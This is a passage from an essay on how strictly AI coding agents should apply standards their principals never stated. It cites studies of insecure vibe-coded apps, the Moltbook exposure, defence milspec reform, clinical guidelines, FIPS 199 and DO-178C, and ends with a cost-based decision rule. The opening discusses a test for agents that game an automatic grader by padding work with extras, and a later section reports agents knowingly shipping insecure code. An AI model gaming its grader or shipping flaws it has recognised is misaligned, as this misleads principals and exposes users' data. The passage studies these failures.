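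None of the three tests is decisive, because an agent that builds a log after calling it unnecessary may be acting from habit. A stronger test would vary what the agent believes about the grading. The prompt should say that the principal does not want the extras but that an automatic grader will count them anyway. If the agent then adds more extras than it does when it expects only the principal to judge the work, it is gaming the measure. Saying only that a checklist will decide the score would not be enough, because the agent could reasonably infer that the principal wants everything on the list.

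## What goes wrong when a standard is left out?

The best argument for applying standards without being asked is that principals are bad at predicting how long they will use a program and who else will use it. A principal may plan to delete a room-booking demo after one meeting, but if colleagues like it, the whole office could be using it a week later. By then the agent has finished its work and won't go back to add the login it left out. If prototypes often turn into products, an agent might serve its principal best by building every demo as though it will last.

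### How prototypes become products

Cito and Bork (2025) recall in *Lost in Code Generation* that even before AI, people who had commissioned a prototype were tempted to treat it as finished once it had a polished interface. The engineers who built it could usually warn against releasing it, because they remembered that they had put off checking the inputs or had never tried the program under heavy load.

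Cito and Bork argue that AI removes much of this protection. An agent's demo is a working program that can take payments and run on a public server, so even someone who tries it may not notice that it is unfinished. Many of the people who commission such programs can't read code and don't know what the agent skipped. They can also go from first idea to public launch in days, often without a separate stage for making the program safe and robust enough for real use.

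Cito and Bork give the example of Leonel Acevedo, who has no technical background. He launched an online service that AI tools had written and won paying customers. He then reported that strangers were getting around the subscription check, using up his paid access to other services and writing junk into his database. Cito and Bork offer this as an illustration and draw no conclusion about how often such things happen.

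*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) comes closer to measuring how often things go wrong. Vibe coding means describing a program in ordinary language and letting an AI agent write it. The researchers searched GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, and found 9,041 applications in which AI had written at least 90% of the code. The median time between an application's first and last recorded changes was about eight days. The researchers found a working link to a live version of 1,007 of the applications, or 11%.

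This isn't the rate at which prototypes become products. Some of these applications were probably meant for the public from the start, and a live page may have no visitors. The researchers also filtered out very small and poorly documented projects, which would include many throwaway demos. But they would have missed any live program whose files did not contain its address.

The code of the live applications is better evidence. Deng and colleagues audited a random 200 of them with AI tools and then checked the findings by hand, counting a flaw only if two researchers agreed that an attacker could exploit it. They traced 174 of the 1,186 flaws to what they call demo-oriented design. In one application, the agent had "encrypted" users' access tokens with a simple encoding that anyone can reverse, and added a comment saying this was for a demo. Another 50 flaws came from work the agent had postponed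 and nobody finished. One login page accepted any password, and its code had a note next to the relevant line to add the password check later.

Together these two causes account for 19% of the flaws. So shortcuts that would be harmless in a demo reach the public, and a note in the code is not enough to prevent this.

### The Moltbook exposure

Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post and comment, went viral at the end of January 2026. Its founder wrote publicly that AI had produced all its code. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, describes what Wiz's researchers found when they browsed the site as ordinary visitors.

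Moltbook kept its data in Supabase, a hosted database that a web page can query directly. The page identifies itself with a key, which any visitor can find in the page's code. This is normal, and it is safe as long as the developer has set up row-level security, rules about which rows each visitor may read or change. Moltbook lacked those rules, so the public key gave any visitor access to the entire database.

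The researchers found the key within minutes. It gave them access to 35,000 email addresses, private messages, and 1.5 million secret tokens, each of which would let an attacker take over an agent's account. Some of the messages contained keys to OpenAI's services, so the damage could have spread beyond Moltbook. Visitors could also rewrite other people's posts, which the researchers confirmed by editing one. They reported the problem on 31 January, and Moltbook closed the last known gap about three hours later. Another security researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had independently found the same flaw, which 404 Media reported in *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent*.

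The database needed access control because it held other people's secrets and anyone on the internet could reach it. This was true as soon as the first stranger signed up, though the site's sudden popularity increased the possible damage. The builder could have known this before launch, because an agent that creates one column for email addresses and another for secret tokens knows what the database will hold, even if the brief never mentions security. Guidance was also available. Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents* quotes O'Reilly as saying that Supabase advises against using the public key to retrieve sensitive data.

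Wiz traced the exposure to a single configuration setting. Like the radio in *The T.J. Hooper*, the missing precaution was easy to add and would have protected people who had no say in the brief.

Moltbook also had no limit on how fast someone could register new agents. As a result, about 17,000 people accounted for its 1.5 million registered agents, which made the site look much busier than it was. This fault was far less serious than exposing private messages. An application that badly needs one security standard may need another much less.

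The Moltbook case supports the prototypes argument less than it first appears to. Moltbook was a public site that went live without a protection it needed from the first day, and Wiz does not describe it as a private demo that slowly gained users. An agent could therefore have recognised the need without predicting any change of plan.

### How common are such faults?

Deng and colleagues audited 200 live applications and found at least one security flaw in 182 of them. They rated about two thirds of all the flaws as high or critical in severity. Broken access control, the kind of fault that exposed Moltbook, affected 64% of the applications. The researchers did not audit human-written applications in the same way, so their results don't show that agents do worse than people.

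More than half of the flaws, 658, came from leaving out a security rule that the program needed but the user had not stated. Typical examples of such rules are scrambling passwords before storing them and checking a user's permissions on the server instead of in the browser.

Accessibility shows a similar pattern. Huq, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*, had coding agents build 90 websites: course catalogues, meal planners and travel journals. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. The prompts described each site's features and left accessibility to the agent. Three automatic checkers examined the pages while a script clicked through them.

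Of the 90 sites the agents built, 80 passed every functional test. But all 90 had accessibility faults, including text with too little contrast against its background, and the average site had about 80 faulty elements. The researchers picked three sites from the highest-scoring quarter for three blind testers to try, and each tester reported between 2 and 10 problems per site.

Websites in general also have many accessibility faults. WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* reports an average of 56.1 detected errors per home page across the top million sites in 2026. That figure comes from a different checker and covers only home pages, so we can't use it to judge whether agents or people build the less accessible sites.

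Lack of knowledge doesn't seem to be the main problem. The agent mentioned accessibility in 39 of the 81 runs with readable reasoning, but it didn't run a check specifically for accessibility in any of the 90 runs. Huq and colleagues then rebuilt 24 of the sites with a Skill, a file of instructions that the agent opens when a task calls for it. The instructions were to audit the site's accessibility after building it. The average accessibility score rose from 88.1 to 92.1 out of 100, but the functional score fell by 19 points.

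That is a lot of damage for a four-point gain. A public website still needs to be accessible, but an agent that adds the accessibility standard late has to retest the rest of the site. On a site that didn't need the full standard, the principal would get the broken features and little benefit.

These findings suggest that agents that do too much, as described earlier, can also do too little. An agent may add elaborate input checks to a ten-line function but leave a database open to strangers.

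### Why maintainers reject working code

Missing standards can also harm the people who look after a program. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), Whitfill and colleagues asked four maintainers, the developers who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written patches. Five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the patches for tasks from three Python projects in SWE-bench Verified. Most of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR excluded its reviews of the others from the main analysis. The maintainers didn't know who had written each patch.

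Reviewers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had previously accepted. The maintainers accepted 68% of those. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores were still 24 percentage points lower than under the automatic tests, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

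That half covers rejections for several reasons, not only missing standards. The maintainers could reject a patch because it didn't solve the problem or because it broke other code, both functional faults that the tests had missed. They could also reject it for poor code quality, which included code that ignored the project's conventions (a missing standard) and code that was too long (an excess). Goel and colleagues cite the result as a reason to study over-editing, but it doesn't show how many patches did too much and how many did too little.

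The design affects the result in other ways too. METR told the maintainers to ignore whether a patch came with proper tests, so the result leaves out one common kind of missing standard. The models had a single attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. An earlier study by METR (2025) is more useful for this question because it scored missing tests, missing documentation and formatting faults separately, but it covered only 18 tasks and one model.

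*Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured missing standards separately from functional faults. It used 21 small programming jobs, each with tests for behaviour and a separate check for one principle of maintainable code. Across 23 combinations of model and setup, 64 of 483 results behaved correctly but failed the maintainability check. That is 13% of all results and about 27% of those that behaved correctly.

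In one job, the agent had to extend an addition function to additional types of number. In 17 of the 23 combinations, the agent wrote a nearly identical copy of the function for each type, although one general version would have handled them all. Both solutions give the right sums, and the copies become a nuisance only when someone adds another type. Nobody will add one to a program that the principal deletes on Thursday evening. The researchers also chose the jobs to expose such weaknesses, so the 27% doesn't describe everyday work.

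Maintainers also want restraint. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 150 tasks. The maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped write the tasks and the conditions a patch must meet before they would accept it. Besides correct behaviour, these conditions can include limits on which files a patch may touch and how many lines it may change. A patch that breaks an essential condition scores zero. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model when the benchmark came out in June 2026, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, though newer models may well do better. The scores don't show why models failed, but an agent that tried to meet every standard it knew could fail by changing too much.

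### When do these cases justify strict treatment?

Moltbook held strangers' secrets. Deng and colleagues chose to audit applications that were live on the internet. The maintainers were reviewing changes to projects that other developers will use and modify for years. The missing standard mattered in each case because the software had real users, real data or a long life. None of this evidence covers private programs that are discarded after a meeting, so it doesn't show that leaving a standard out of them does harm. If the room-booking demo had Moltbook's fault, an intruder would see only made-up bookings.

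An agent could therefore apply a standard strictly when one of these facts is present and less strictly otherwise. This works only if agents respond to such facts, and an experiment by Deng and colleagues suggests that they do. For each of 70 flaws they had found, the researchers restored the program to its state before the flaw appeared and asked an agent to do the same job again, three times under each of eight conditions. The table shows how often the flaw came back under six of those conditions.

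| Change to the basic setup | Flaw came back |
|---|---|
| None: short request, GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.7% |
| The request adds "ready for production" | 11.0% |
| The agent has a set of security instructions | 11.9% |
| The request asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.2% |
| The request gives detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |

Three words about the program's purpose worked about as well as a set of security instructions. Those three words cut the rate of flaws that came from unstated security rules from 24.2% to 6.1%. A principal can therefore get much of the protection by saying what a program is for, without naming any standards.

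Detailed technical instructions made things worse. Deng and colleagues think the agent followed them so literally that it used less of its own judgement about security. It may have treated the instructions as complete. A principal who writes a thorough brief should therefore not assume that the agent will fill the gaps.

In the experiment, the researchers checked only whether one known flaw came back, and did not record what else the agent built. The phrase "ready for production" may also have led it to add login pages and logs that nobody needed. The result is evidence that agents respond to a stated purpose, but it doesn't show whether they do only as much as that purpose requires.

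### What if nobody knows how the program will be used?

The original objection still partly holds, because many briefs don't mention future use and a principal's plans can change after the agent has finished. If the 11% figure were typical, most of the work of fully hardening every program would be wasted, but a single leak can do more harm than many unnecessary login pages.

One option is to postpone the decision. Cito and Bork suggest checking an AI-built program at natural pauses, such as just before it goes live or when a prototype starts to gain users. Most standards could wait until then. But someone has to recognise these moments, and a principal who sends colleagues a link may not think of that as a launch. If nobody returns to the postponed work, the result can be a failure like the login page that accepted any password.

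Warnings from the agent are not reliable either. In 90 of the 434 replayed jobs in which a flaw came back, the agent recognised the risk but still delivered the insecure code, often with a comment or recommendation instead of a fix.

How far the objection holds depends on whether fixing the problem later would still help. If the office adopts the room-booking demo, an agent can darken the grey text that same day, and little is lost. Clumsy code mostly wastes the principal's time, and the principal is entitled to take that risk. But nobody can take back leaked messages or passwords, and the people they belong to never agreed to the shortcut. An agent that doesn't know how its work will be used has good reason to be strict about standards that protect against this kind of harm.

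An agent can be strict without building the full protection at once. It can ask whether anyone will enter real data. If it gets no answer, it can fill the demo with invented names and set it to run only on the principal's own computer. Anyone who later wants to put the program online would have to change that setting, and the agent can leave a warning there that the program has no access control and must not hold real bookings until it does.

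## How do engineering, defence and medicine keep standards in proportion?

People over-applied standards long before AI agents did. For decades, American defence buyers wrote whole chains of military specifications into their contracts, and doctors can make the same mistake by following every guideline that fits a patient. Reformers in both fields have tried to correct this. Computer security and aviation have procedures for deciding, before work starts, how much of a standard a job needs.

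### Specifications that cite other specifications

The US Department of Defense used to prescribe what it bought in great detail. GAO's *Acquisition Reform* (1994), a report by the office that audits the government for Congress, distinguishes military specifications, which describe products such as the wire for a circuit, from military standards, which describe how to make and test them. Both kinds of document, which officials called "milspecs", had sensible purposes, such as making equipment from different suppliers work together and protecting the government against fraud.

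By 1994 there were about 31,000 military specifications (milspecs), according to the Department of Defense's reform plan, *Blueprint for Change* (1994). Government Executive's *Reforming the Standards* (1996) blames milspecs for $300 hammers and a 700-page contract for chocolate-chip cookies.

Much of the excess came in through references. A military specification typically cited 10 to 20 other documents, and each of those cited more. If a contract named one specification and every document cited ten new ones, the contractor would face 10 documents at the first step, 100 at the second and 1,000 at the third. Real documents often cite the same sources, so the true total was smaller, but nobody had chosen most of these documents for the product in question.

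The department had rules on how much of the chain of cited documents was binding at each stage. In early design, every milspec was guidance only. During engineering development, the contractor had to follow the documents named in the contract and those they cited directly, though officials often broke this limit. In production, the rules set no limit on how far down the chain documents were binding.

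Those who wrote the milspecs expected buyers to tailor them to each purchase, but buyers often cited the whole document. The Department of Defense team attributed excessive referencing to risk aversion, ignorance, habit and a belief that more requirements are better. Programme managers also had an incentive to use the approved milspec because it kept them safe from criticism. If they obtained permission to use a commercial standard instead, they could expect close scrutiny if anything went wrong.

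### What the 18% estimate covers

The best-known figure for the cost of all this comes from Coopers & Lybrand's *The Department of Defense (DoD) Regulatory Cost Premium* (1994). The consulting firm did the study with another company, TASC, at the request of William Perry, who became defense secretary that year. According to GAO (1996), the consultants surveyed contractors and identified over 120 "cost drivers" in laws and regulations, which the contractors said raised the prices the department paid by 18%. If so, abolishing all of these rules would have cut prices by about 15%, for example from $118 to $100.

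The figure, often useful in arguments against milspecs, covers acquisition regulations and government oversight in general, so milspecs account for only part of it. It also rests on the answers of companies that stood to gain from lighter rules. A rule that raises the price may still be worth having if it prevents fraud or faulty equipment. GAO warned in 1996 that actual savings from the reforms might be significantly less than 18%.

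### Perry reverses the default

On 29 June 1994 Perry signed the memorandum published as the Department of Defense's *Specifications & Standards* (1994). For new systems and major upgrades, it set an order of preference:

1. a performance specification, which states what the product must do and leaves the design to the supplier
2. a non-government standard, if a performance specification is not practicable
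3. a milspec, as a last resort and with a waiver from the official who approves the programme's major steps

Perry's order required managers to justify using a milspec, whereas previously they had to justify departing from one. During production, product specifications named in the contract and the documents they cited directly remained binding, but Perry reduced everything further down the chain of references to guidance. Standards on how to manage a project or run a factory also became guidance.

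The order had exceptions. Buying more of an item already in stock needed no waiver, and the director of naval nuclear propulsion could still choose the standards for ships' reactors. Perry also told managers to challenge the requirements, because he thought the trouble began when officials decided what they needed, before anyone chose a standard.

It is hard to tell how much money this saved. Perry predicted billions of dollars in savings after the first year, but GAO found no reliable data behind the prediction. The department had been trying to reduce its reliance on milspecs for over 20 years with modest success, and 17 of the new plan's 24 recommendations resembled earlier ones. Most of the proposed measures of progress counted documents or events, such as the number of milspecs in use, and would not have shown whether weapons became cheaper or arrived sooner.

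Some officials then over-applied the reform. One official had already complained to the planning team that it was prescribing a "grab bag" of practices for every programme, regardless of its needs. The armed services later banned many milspecs at once, without checking what each one was for or whether a commercial substitute existed.

Dropping standards also had risks. The Department of Defense team had warned that, with fewer references in its milspecs, the department might buy items that didn't meet users' needs. It also expected that a greater variety of commercial parts could affect the cost of operating and maintaining equipment. These forecasts don't show how much harm the reform did.

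### Twelve drugs for one patient

A clinical practice guideline recommends how to treat a disease, based on research and expert judgement. Boyd, Darer and colleagues (2005), in *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Quality of Care for Older Patients With Multiple Comorbid Diseases*, worked out what would happen if a doctor followed every relevant guideline for one patient. They imagined a 79-year-old woman with five common conditions of moderate severity: osteoporosis, osteoarthritis, type 2 diabetes, high blood pressure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lung disease).

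They looked for the lightest treatment plan that still complied with the guidelines. Where they had a choice, they picked generic drugs with the fewest daily doses and the lowest risk of side effects, and when one drug could treat two conditions, they used it for both.

The woman would still need 12 drugs. She would take 19 doses a day at five different times, plus a weekly tablet for her bones. The guidelines gave her 14 activities besides taking drugs. Without insurance the drugs would cost her $406.45 a month, or $4,877 a year.

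Some of the advice conflicted. The osteoporosis guideline recommended weight-bearing exercise, but the diabetes guideline advised caution about it if her diabetes had badly damaged the nerves in her feet. *Developing clinical practice guidelines*, a later article, identifies two conflicts in which a drug for one of her conditions could worsen another. Anti-inflammatory painkillers for her joints could raise her blood pressure, and hydrochlorothiazide, a drug for blood pressure, could raise her blood sugar.

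Each guideline might be sound for a patient with one disease, but problems arise when a patient with several diseases is treated under several guidelines at once. Boyd and colleagues examined guidelines for nine common chronic diseases and found that only four addressed older people with several conditions. None discussed the total burden of treatment on the patient, and only the diabetes guideline compared the patient's life expectancy with how long a treatment takes to help.

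Because the woman is imaginary, Boyd and colleagues could not measure whether the full plan would have left her better or worse off than a shorter one. They did show that complete compliance can be expensive, hard to carry out and partly contradictory, even when the plan is designed to be as simple as possible.

They also worried about schemes that pay doctors for specific items of care. A doctor could lose money by leaving out a drug that the patient would be better off without. A training rubric that gives an agent points for each extra creates much the same incentive.

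Doctors don't have time to follow every guideline. Scherer and Burgers (2024), in *Is 'too much medicine' a guideline-driven phenomenon?*, cite a simulation in which an American family doctor would need up to 27 hours per working day to follow all applicable guidelines. Without a way to set priorities, what a doctor leaves out may depend on which topic came up last in the appointment.

### How advice on multiple conditions has changed

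In 2016 NICE, the body that writes national guidelines for the health service in England, published a guideline on treating people with several long-term conditions. It warns that the evidence for single-disease advice often comes from people who have no other condition and take fewer drugs. It then sets out a procedure for the doctor and patient:

1. Find out how the illnesses and their treatments affect the patient's daily life.
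2. Ask what matters most to the patient, such as living longer, staying independent or taking fewer drugs.
3. Review each treatment for its likely benefit and harm to this person, and consider what to stop as well as what to start.
4. Agree on a written plan that records who is responsible for coordinating the care.

Doctors should use the procedure for anyone who takes 15 or more regular medicines and consider it for those who take 10 to 14. The guideline also gives an example of a treatment that may no longer be needed. There is no consistent evidence that patients who have taken bisphosphonates, a common type of bone drug, for three years would benefit from three more years or be harmed by stopping. The doctor should therefore discuss stopping, taking account of the patient's fracture risk and life expectancy.

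NICE states that its recommendations are not mandatory, though professionals must take them fully into account. A doctor may depart from a recommendation for a good reason, but not because they did not know about it.

Guidelines for single diseases have changed less. *Making clinical guidelines work for people with multiple long term conditions* (Pretorius, Bartle and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 56 NICE guidelines. Fifty-five gave some advice on patients who also had another condition, but only 11 explicitly mentioned multiple long-term conditions, and none had a section on them. *Are Canadian Clinical Practice Guidelines Accounting for Adults With Multiple Chronic Diseases?* (Tseng, Brar and colleagues, 2025) found that 72% of 2,509 recommendations concerned a single disease. Those guidelines date from 2012 to 2018, so the newest Canadian advice may be better.

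Writing an exception for every combination would not work. Pretorius and colleagues counted 4,256 ways to pair one of the 56 guidelines with another condition, and the guidelines mentioned 379 of them, about 9%. Patients with three or more conditions add many more combinations. Scherer and Burgers estimate that a guideline covering all of them could run to thousands of pages. NICE's general procedure can handle combinations that no author foresaw. An agent also needs to handle unforeseen combinations of standards and jobs.

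### Grading security by the harm a failure could do

US federal agencies must rate their computer systems before they choose how to protect them. NIST, the government's standards institute, published the method in *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), usually known as FIPS 199. Private firms can choose whether to use it.

An agency starts by listing the types of information in the system. For each type, it asks how much harm would follow from a loss of confidentiality (the wrong people see the information), integrity (someone wrongly changes or destroys it) or availability (people cannot get at it when they need it). Each answer is one of three levels:

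| Level | Expected effect | Possible harm to individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Limited | Minor |
| Moderate | Serious | Significant, but no deaths or life-threatening injuries |
| High | Severe or catastrophic | Deaths or life-threatening injuries |

For confidentiality, the agency can also answer "not applicable", for example when the information is already public.

The agency then combines the answers. For each of the three concerns, the system takes the highest level of any information in it, and never less than low. For confidentiality this means:

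C = max(low, C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ)

Here Cᵢ is the level for information type i, and "not applicable" ranks below low. The system's overall level is the highest of its three results, which NIST calls the high-water mark.

One of NIST's examples is a power plant that supplies a large military base. The plant's control system holds sensor readings and routine office information. The sensor readings rate high for integrity and availability, because false or missing readings could be disastrous, but anyone may see them. The office information rates low for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The system as a whole therefore rates low for confidentiality and high for the other two. The managers then raise confidentiality to moderate, because an intruder could learn how the control system works.

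NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* lists safeguards, or controls, for each overall level. The low list has roughly 150 items, the moderate list 290 and the high list 370, counting additions to basic controls separately. Another list covers privacy. NIST describes each list as a starting point that the agency should adapt.

Open Security Architecture's *PL-11 Baseline Tailoring*, which reproduces NIST's text, names six steps for doing so. The examples here are illustrations:

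1. Identify common controls, which the wider organisation already provides, such as guards at the building's entrance.
2. Apply scoping considerations, which remove controls that have nothing to act on. A machine without a wireless connection needs no wireless rules.
3. Select compensating controls, which protect equally well in another way.
4. Fill in the values a control leaves open, such as how many days to keep a log.
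5. Add controls if the list falls short.
6. Give the details people need to put the controls into practice.

Tailoring can therefore make the list longer as well as shorter. The agency must also write down its reasons. According to an earlier edition of NIST's catalogue, reproduced as *3.4 documenting the control selection process*, the authorizing official needs these reasons to make an informed decision. This official is the senior person who accepts the remaining risk and lets the system operate.

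### How aviation software grades its checks

Aircraft makers use a similar approach for software. RTCA, an American organisation that develops aviation standards, published *DO-178C* in 2011, and regulators accept it as a way to show that software is fit to fly. Engineers first work out the worst effect a software fault could have on the aircraft. That effect sets the software's level, and the level sets how many objectives the developers must meet. Some objectives also require independence, meaning someone other than the author does the checking.

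| Level | Worst effect of a fault | Objectives | With independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, normally the loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor, such as a slightly heavier workload | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

Levels A to C have similar numbers of objectives and differ mainly in how many need an independent check. The largest drop, of 36 objectives, comes between levels C and D.

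Test coverage requirements are graded too. Level D has none. At level C, tests must run every statement in the program. Level B adds every outcome of every decision, and level A adds proof that each condition within a decision can by itself change the decision's outcome. A flat 90% coverage rule would be too weak for a flight control computer and pointless for many less critical programs.

### The room-booking demo under FIPS 199

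The demo's principal is probably not a federal agency, but the procedure is easy to try on the demo. Its only information is a set of invented bookings, and nobody is harmed if a stranger reads them, so confidentiality is not applicable. If someone changes the bookings, or the program fails during the meeting, the principal suffers some embarrassment, which is a limited effect, so integrity and availability are low. A system cannot rate below low, so the demo rates low on all three.

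The table compares this with two other versions of the program:

| Version | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bookings, one meeting | Low (the minimum) | Low | Low | Low |
| Real bookings with nothing private, used by the office | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Real bookings that reveal who is seeing the company doctor | Moderate | Low | Low | Moderate |

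The middle version resembles NIST's example of routine administrative information, which also rates low throughout. The last version rates higher because FIPS 199 counts a loss of privacy as harm to individuals, and one moderate rating is enough to raise the whole system's rating.

The ratings rule out the two stricter lists of controls, which saves a lot of work. But they put a program for one meeting in the same class as one that the office relies on every day, and even the low list calls for user accounts and event logs. An agent that relied on the ratings alone would still build the login and the audit log. *DO-178C* avoids this problem with level E, which has no objectives.

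Under NIST's method, the agent has to make the remaining reductions by tailoring. The principal's computer already requires a password, so that password can count as a common control in place of a login in the demo. The event log is out of scope because the demo has no real users or records to investigate. The agent writes down both reasons, and the principal, acting as the authorizing official, accepts them.

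FIPS 199 covers only security, not whether eight people can read the screen or whether the code needs tests. A complete procedure for agents would also have to cover what could go wrong for users with disabilities and for whoever maintains the program.

### What these procedures share

NIST and RTCA both consider possible harm before choosing rules. An agent that starts with the standards it can recall and asks whether each could be relevant will nearly always answer yes for a program with a screen, some data and some code. If it starts with what could go wrong, most of those standards never come up. Contract law's necessity test is similar because it starts from what the contract needs to function.

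People following these procedures also put exceptions in writing, so that a later reader can tell a decision from an oversight. The procedures differ in which choice needs a written reason, and this strongly affects behaviour because most people prefer the option without paperwork. NIST asks for reasons when an agency drops a control, which suits an organisation that might neglect security. Perry asked for them when a manager wanted to use a milspec, because his organisation habitually asked for too much.

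Finally, a named person accepts the risk. For a federal system, this is the authorizing official. Under Perry's order, it was the official who signed the waiver. In NICE's procedure, the patient agrees to the plan. The people doing the work then don't have to add things just to protect themselves. However, an airline cannot accept a risk on behalf of its passengers, so a regulator has to agree to the software's level.

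### How the procedures fail

One failure is over-classification, or rating a job as more dangerous than it is. The high-water mark makes this likely in mixed systems. In the power plant, harmless office information falls under the strictest controls because it is in a system rated high. The best remedy is to keep such information separate from the parts that need the high rating. *DO-178C* lets engineers separate software in a similar way within a single computer, if they can show that a fault in the less critical software cannot affect the rest. NIST's *RA-2 Security Categorization* also lets agencies rank systems more finely within a level. For an agent, keeping real data out of a demo provides the same kind of separation.

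People may also give a system a higher rating than it needs to protect themselves from blame. FIPS 199 sets a minimum for each rating but has no check against rating too high, and the only time managers in NIST's examples change a rating, they raise it. An official who rates a system too low may have to answer for a breach, while the burden of rating it too high is spread over the whole project.

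The opposite mistake is to leave a rating unchanged when the facts change. NIST tells agencies to revisit ratings throughout a system's life. The room-booking demo's rating would no longer be reliable once someone entered a real name.

Tailoring can also fail because people are afraid to do it. The milspec system allowed tailoring for years before 1994, but fear of blame kept many buyers from using it. The Department of Defense reform team also foresaw that buyers might get around the limit on references by naming the lower-tier documents directly in the contract, which would have made them binding again. An agent has no career to protect, but it may still apply standards the job doesn't need if its training penalized omissions but not unnecessary additions.

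Tailoring also takes work. The same team expected that reviewing existing purchase documents for hidden requirements would take $10 million and 100 work-years annually for five years. That may be worthwhile for weapons that stay in service for decades. For the demo, an agent could write a separate reason for each of the 150 or so low-level controls within minutes, but the principal would need longer to read them than to watch the presentation. A few facts justify nearly all the omissions: the data are invented, the program runs on one computer, and the principal will delete it after the meeting. The agent can state those facts once and name only the controls it kept.

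## How can an agent decide how strictly to apply a standard?

Engineers who follow *DO-178C* know how much harm a fault could do before they decide how thoroughly to check a program. An agent with a two-line brief has to infer the possible harm from the brief and its context, then decide whether to apply a standard, leave it out or ask.

### Cues that raise or lower the presumption

An agent starts with a presumption about how strictly to apply a standard, and facts about the job strengthen or weaken that presumption. The exceptions are standards that the principal can't waive, because of the law or other people's safety. The agent doesn't get to decide how strictly to apply those.

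| Cue | Strengthens the presumption | Weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Real names, health records, passwords | Invented or already public data |
| Users | Strangers, customers, someone with a screen reader | The principal and a few colleagues |
| Expected life | Years of use and other people to maintain it | Deletion after one meeting |
| Reversibility | A mistake could leak messages or send money | Someone can correct a mistake the same day |
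| Deadline and budget | Several weeks, with money for a review | Two days |
| Existing practice | The project already has tests and logs | The principal accepted earlier jobs without them |
| Express choices | "It has to pass the audit in May" | "Delete everything afterwards" |

The data, the users, how long the software is expected to last and how easily mistakes can be undone mainly indicate how much damage leaving out a standard could do. A deadline does not indicate this. If a clinic wants a program for real patient records by Thursday, the program still needs access control, even though the short deadline makes it harder to include. The agent should tell the clinic that the deadline conflicts with protecting the records.

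An explicit choice by the principal takes priority over the other cues. If the principal writes "no login" and the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that they will regret it, the agent should still leave out the login, but it can explain its concern in a sentence.

An agent can check some cues without asking anyone. If the project folder contains an export from the company's staff directory, the data may well be real, even if the brief calls the program a demo. A script that publishes the program to a public web address suggests that strangers could reach it.

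### A rule for weighing the options

The following rule shows how the cues could combine. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a tested method.

Let q be the chance that the principal wants the standard met, C the cost of meeting it needlessly, and L the loss from leaving it out when the principal wanted it. L doesn't include the work of meeting the standard, because a principal who wants it would pay for that anyway. Applying the standard is a mistake only if the principal didn't want it, so the expected cost is (1 − q)C. Omitting it silently is a mistake only if the principal did want it, so the expected cost is qL. Applying is therefore cheaper when

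q > C / (C + L)

If omitting a standard the principal wants is as bad as doing needless work, the agent should apply any standard that the principal more likely than not wants. The worse the omission would be compared with the needless work, the less likely it has to be that the principal wants the standard for the agent to apply it.

The agent usually has two more options. It can ask, which adds a loss of A whatever the answer is. It can also leave the standard out and say so in one line of its closing message. Reading that line adds a loss of N, but if the principal did want the standard, the notice reduces the loss from L to L′ because they find out in time to do something about it. The expected loss from omitting the standard with a notice is qL′ + N.

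In the room-booking demo, an agent can treat access control and audit logs as one package and measure everything in hours. Building and reviewing them would waste 12 hours if nobody needs them. There is a 10% chance that the principal does want them, in which case omitting them silently would lose 20 hours, but only 4 if the principal has read a notice about the omission. The notice takes three minutes (0.05 hours) to read. Asking a question takes an hour, mostly because the agent has to wait for the answer.

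Now suppose the brief adds that 300 staff will use the tool next week. The chance that the principal wants the protection rises to 95%, and leaving it out without saying so would lose 100 hours. Leaving it out with a notice would still lose 30 hours, because there is little time to rebuild the program before people start using it.

| Option | Demo for eight colleagues | Tool for 300 staff |
|---|---|---|
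| Apply | 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 | 0.05 × 12 = 0.6 |
| Omit silently | 0.1 × 20 = 2 | 0.95 × 100 = 95 |
| Ask | 1 | 1 |
| Omit with a notice | 0.1 × 4 + 0.05 = 0.45 | 0.95 × 30 + 0.05 = 28.55 |

For the demo, the agent should leave out the login and the log and mention that it did so. Building them would cost 24 times as much on average. For the staff tool, building them is best, slightly ahead of asking. (If the tool held private information about the staff, data protection law might require access control, and the agent wouldn't need the calculation.)

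The same costs also determine how likely the principal has to be to want the standard before each option becomes the cheapest:

| Cheapest option | Demo | Staff tool |
|---|---|---|
| Omit silently | q below 0.3% | q below 0.07% |
| Omit with a notice | 0.3% to 24% | 0.07% to 3% |
| Ask | 24% to 92% | 3% to 92% |
| Apply | above 92% | above 92% |

An agent should silently skip most of the standards it can recall. The demo takes no card payments, for example, so the agent needn't mention the rules on protecting card numbers.

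As the stakes rise, the agent should ask in many cases where a notice would otherwise have been enough. The threshold for applying the standard rather than asking stays at 1 − A/C, because the calculation assumes that a question always gets the right answer. It depends only on how burdensome the question is compared with the work. On an overnight job with nobody to ask, the agent has to choose between the work and the notice. It should build the protection if q is above 75% for the demo, or above 28% for the staff tool.

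The agent should never ask about a precaution that takes less work than asking. Darkening the demo's grey text takes five minutes, so the agent should do it without asking.

### Where the rule can fail

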